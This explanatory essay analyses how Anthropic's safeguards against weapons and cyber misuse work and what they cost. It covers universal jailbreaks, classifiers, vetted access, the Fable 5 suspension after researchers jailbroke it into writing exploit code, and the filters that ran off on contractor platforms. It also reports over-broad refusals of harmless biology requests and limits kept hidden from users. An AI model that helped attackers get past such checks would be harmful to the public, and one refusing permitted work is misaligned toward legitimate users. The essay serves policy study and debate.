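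Anthropic doesn't design its safeguards to stop the most capable attackers, on the grounds that further tests should confirm that the model wouldn't meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. Critics of safeguards give a different reason, that such attackers can't be stopped. Both reasons support excluding these attackers when a model doesn't help them. But if a later model does, Anthropic's reason no longer applies, and the company has to either try to stop them or find another justification.

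### The focus on universal jailbreaks

The deployment standard requires a model to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) interprets this as putting significant obstacles on the most likely routes to a weapon. The company rejects stricter readings that would require it to guard against every route or stop every attempt, because the drawbacks would be disproportionate to the benefits.

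Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of detailed, accurate answers over weeks or months. It therefore focuses on stopping what it calls highly effective universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a field and preserve most of the model's ability.

Anthropic trains the model to refuse, and separate classifiers check inputs and outputs in real time. Other measures are meant to limit how long a jailbreak keeps working if it gets past these defences. Slower programs scan past conversations for signs of jailbreaks, outside researchers can earn a bounty for reporting one, and contractors search forums and black markets for them. When Anthropic finds a new jailbreak, it can have a language model write many variations and train the classifiers on them.

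Anthropic expected that a publicly known jailbreak of this kind would be available on at most one day in every five to ten, or at most 18 to 36 days of a 26-week project. Someone who needed advice whenever an experiment failed would often have to wait, but someone who could ask everything in one session would need only one of those days. Anthropic accepts that its protection is weaker against the single-session attack, which it considers less likely.

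Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) states that the company knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025, although those it found privately had taken longer to fix than it had hoped. It had raised its top bounty from $26,000 to $45,000 and averaged more than 100 active participants a month. It had also given less priority to the slower monitoring of past conversations, which it hadn't found "actionable enough to prioritize". That monitoring was partly a way to discover jailbreaks, so the change weakens one of the layers that could detect an attacker after the filters had failed, though it doesn't mean the company stopped banning people.

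In the same report, Anthropic considers attackers who don't rely on public jailbreaks. They might find a jailbreak themselves, buy one, misuse a trusted customer's account, steal the weights, or ask only innocent-looking questions. Anthropic considers all of these less likely than the use of a public jailbreak, though it says an attacker could plausibly find a private one. It points out that extensive testing has turned up only a limited number of jailbreaks, most of which seemed to make the model's answers much worse. If a jailbreak were for sale, every other buyer would have to leave it unreported, and buying it would add to the risk of detection. These arguments are reasonable for a novice but less convincing for a group with its own specialists, since UK AISI's experts have repeatedly found new universal jailbreaks within hours.

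### Known weapons and new ones

The February report separates two threats that the 2025 documents had mostly treated together:

| | Known chemical or biological weapons | New chemical or biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed attackers | Individuals or small groups with limited resources | Moderately resourced groups, such as teams backed by experts |
| What a model might add | Expert-level guidance for people without expertise | Ideas and design work, like a team of leading scientists |
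| Main protection in February 2026 | Classifiers and the other ASL-3 measures | The model's own limits, with continued testing |
| Risk as Anthropic stated it | "Very low but not negligible" | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic's estimate for known weapons is a judgement without a stated probability. In one of the trials that informed it, participants had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet, a ratio of 2.53. This was below the company's threshold of 2.8, and every plan contained a critical failure. The company applied the stronger protections anyway, partly because it is hard to predict from a two-day exercise whether someone would succeed over months of real work.

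For new weapons, Anthropic relied on evidence that the model wasn't good enough to help build them. When experts with doctorates used Claude to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus, their protocols contained an average of 5.6 critical failures. Anthropic treated an average of 1.8 or more as ruling out dangerous ability. This kind of argument can hold no matter how determined the attacker is, but only until the model improves.

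Once a model can significantly help skilled groups make new weapons with potential for damage far beyond that of COVID-19, Anthropic says in the report, developers should ensure that even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers are unlikely to jailbreak it reliably. Protecting such a model against theft would probably require roughly the fourth of the five security levels defined by RAND, an American think tank.

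Anthropic's later models have come closer to that point. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold for new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, Anthropic said the model gave limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons. It was unsure how much the model might speed up the work of people with expertise, the group that critics say safeguards cannot stop.

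OpenAI and Google DeepMind have set similar thresholds. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated a model "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, and "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. In its September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind considered whether helping attackers with low to medium resources would add to expected harm on a severe scale. A trained biologist with little money would belong to Google DeepMind's group but wouldn't be a novice in OpenAI's sense.

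All three companies classify attackers mainly by skill or resources. They address motivation only indirectly, for example in Anthropic's reference to "persistent attempts". This makes sense because a company can test how much a model helps a novice or an expert, but not how long either would keep trying.

### Vetted access to the strongest models

A developer can withhold its most dangerous capabilities from the public instead of relying only on filters to stop determined users. Anthropic did this in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies. In June it tried a compromise, offering the same underlying model as Fable 5 to the public and as Mythos 5 to vetted partners. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8,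 answers instead.

Someone who jailbroke Fable's classifiers could reach the stronger model's abilities, whereas no prompt from an ordinary account could have reached Mythos Preview. To use a model the public can't access, an attacker has to pass the vetting, take over a vetted user's account or steal the weights. The Russian-speaking extortionist failed to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but other criminals have used stolen API keys, so vetting the original customer is not enough.

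The risk that an exempt account is stolen or misused grows as a developer exempts more people from its safeguards. By February 2026, Anthropic had allowed one large life-sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from the biological classifiers. If one exempt account in 10,000 were stolen or misused each year (an invented rate), that customer would average one case a year if it used all its exemptions. Since November 2025, Anthropic has given exemptions at large organisations only to the individual employees who need them.

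In September 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity and said that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Some of the pressure for such limits came from the US government, which had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

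When Anthropic launched Fable, it said that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. Its goal for the model's filters was to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. This goal suits cybercrime better than biological weapons, where a single attacker could be enough.

### The suspension of Fable 5

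Fable 5 had been available for three days when a report of a jailbreak led to its suspension. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June, after learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

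Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. The company called the method a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes. If its tests were right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. In the notation of the opening section, evasion had become easier for one task (a lower *e*), but the alternative was already easy (a low *a*).

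The company explains the episode partly by what it calls a safety margin. It sets the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless but resemble dangerous ones, so that fewer dangerous requests get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. A jailbreak can therefore produce a response that the safeguards were set to block but that isn't dangerous.

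This account comes mostly from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the jailbreak look minor. But it shows why the number of successful jailbreaks is a poor measure of danger. The government reacted before establishing how much the jailbreak added to what attackers could already do, and every customer lost access for more than two weeks, including the defenders who were using Mythos 5. Anthropic then trained a classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

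### What safeguards cost legitimate users

At launch, Fable's classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but the rate for a particular user could be much higher. Suppose that 2% of sessions concern biology and that Opus, the weaker model, takes over in 90% of them. Biology would add only 1.8 percentage points to the overall rate, even though biologists would be switched to Opus in most of their biology sessions. Anthropic did divert most requests related to biology and chemistry when it released Fable. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad.

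Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology-related diversions by about 85% in the company's own tests. Many of the requests it stopped diverting were everyday health or educational questions, so the change may have reduced protection only slightly. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users would also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Legitimate users can also switch to other models. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

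An earlier experiment measured the trade-off more directly. When Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of known jailbreaks, the success rate of later attacks fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the false-alarm rate on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. That looks like a good trade-off for a company worried about a pandemic, though a researcher who was already losing more than one in six legitimate answers may disagree. Anthropic expects that training on more examples of harmless biology could reduce the false alarms.

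Classifiers also need computing power, because another model has to read what the user and the main model write. In May 2025, Anthropic called the extra load "moderate" but gave no figure. Earlier that year, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported in a research paper, *Constitutional Classifiers*, that their version of the system added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Those figures don't apply to Fable, whose classifiers cover much more. Safeguards take staff time too. In the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them by moving people from other teams.

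The loss of privacy is harder to measure. Anthropic keeps all traffic, including business customers' traffic, on Fable, Mythos and future models of similar ability for 30 days. It says it won't train models on this data, logs every time an employee looks at it, and deletes almost all of it after the 30 days. The stored data can reveal an attack spread over many requests. But a hospital or law firm may be unable to accept the storage whatever Anthropic promises, and would then have to use a weaker model.

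Vetting favours people whose organisations a developer already knows. Anthropic reported in February that exemptions from its biological classifiers applied to a few hundred people, not counting the life-sciences company and government users with security clearances. A biologist at a small university, or in a country with few ties to American companies, may have as good a reason to use the model but much less chance of approval. In cybersecurity, this means the organisations with the weakest defences may be the last to get the best tools.

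Some of Fable's restrictions applied to developing advanced language models rather than to weapons or hacking. Anthropic had planned to limit the model's help with this work without telling users. Willison reports that after researchers protested, the company apologised and promised to make the limits visible. Hiding a restriction makes it harder for an attacker to probe, but an honest researcher who doesn't know about it may rely on bad results and has no reason to ask for an exemption.

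### When a small reduction in risk is worth the cost

Whether these costs are justified depends on how much harm the safeguards prevent. If they lower the yearly probability of a catastrophe by Δ*p*, the catastrophe would cost *L*, and the safeguards cost society *C* a year, they pay for themselves when

Δ*p* × *L* > *C*

Anthropic's February report quotes an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. Suppose safeguards cost $600 million a year (an invented figure) in computing, wasted time and lost research. They would be worth having if they reduced the annual probability of a catastrophe of that size by at least 1 in 27,000. Defenders of strict safeguards can reasonably say that nobody needs to be sure of such a tiny reduction to act on the possibility.

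However, the benefit depends on how much the safeguards reduce the probability of a catastrophe after attackers have turned to alternatives. If nearly everyone able to build a weapon could use an open-weight model instead, the safeguards might lower the yearly risk by only one in a million. The benefit would then be worth $16 million, far less than the assumed cost. The size of the catastrophe alone can't show whether the safeguards are worth their cost, because the reduction in probability is unknown.

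Anthropic says that Mythos 5 made parts of its scientists' drug-design work about ten times faster, so blocking biology requests could also lead to deaths if it delays an important treatment. Those deaths would be spread over many diseases and hard to trace to a safeguard, whereas a pandemic could overwhelm hospitals everywhere at once. Some people would accept greater losses on average to avoid the pandemic, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance knowing that the insurer expects to profit.

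Anthropic's decisions suggest how uncertain the balance is between preventing new weapons and allowing biological research. In February it doubted that any way of reducing the risk from such weapons to a very low level would benefit society on balance, given the harm to research. In June it blocked most biology on its best public model, and by August it had undone much of that. These decisions are consistent, since the company was responding first to a more capable model and then to better classifiers. But they don't settle how much research it would be right to give up if the classifiers couldn't be improved.

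### Criticism from both sides

Narayanan, Kapoor and Lazar argued against refusal training in 2023, and the charge that such safeguards are for show follows from their argument. If a serious attacker can use another model, the filters mostly affect students and researchers, and the company gets credit for caution for restricting them. The Amazon episode gives this some support, since Anthropic itself said that much weaker models could produce the behaviour it had failed to block.

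Anthropic can reply that it blocks some harmless requests because they are close to dangerous ones. That is plausible for a model that builds exploits better than every open alternative. It is less persuasive when the blocked answer is in a textbook, and the 85% cut in August suggests that many of the early interventions were unnecessary. But a safeguard that is too broad can still stop some attackers. Anyone who claims that it is only for show must also assume that nobody dangerous depends on the best hosted models. That assumption is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

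Other critics think the safeguards are too weak, and their best evidence comes from Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic relied on outside vendors to vet these people, and many vendors could not screen out even the less skilled attackers that ASL-3 was designed to stop.

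Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, so someone who wanted sustained advice could have sought it without a jailbreak. The figures don't show that anyone did. The public version of the February report, published while this was happening, said that a few hundred users remained exempt. Its estimate of "very low" risk therefore left out a much larger group who had access without classifiers. An attacker would have had to learn of the gap and get hired, but that may be easier for a novice than finding a universal jailbreak.

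Outsiders also question Anthropic's judgement that its models can't yet help experts enough to cross the threshold for new weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* calls for new tests of this ability, more trials with human participants, and independent risk assessments. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports but did not do so in August, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He thinks it should at least request one next time. Without such a review, Anthropic decides which attackers its safeguards need to stop while also profiting from the model's release.
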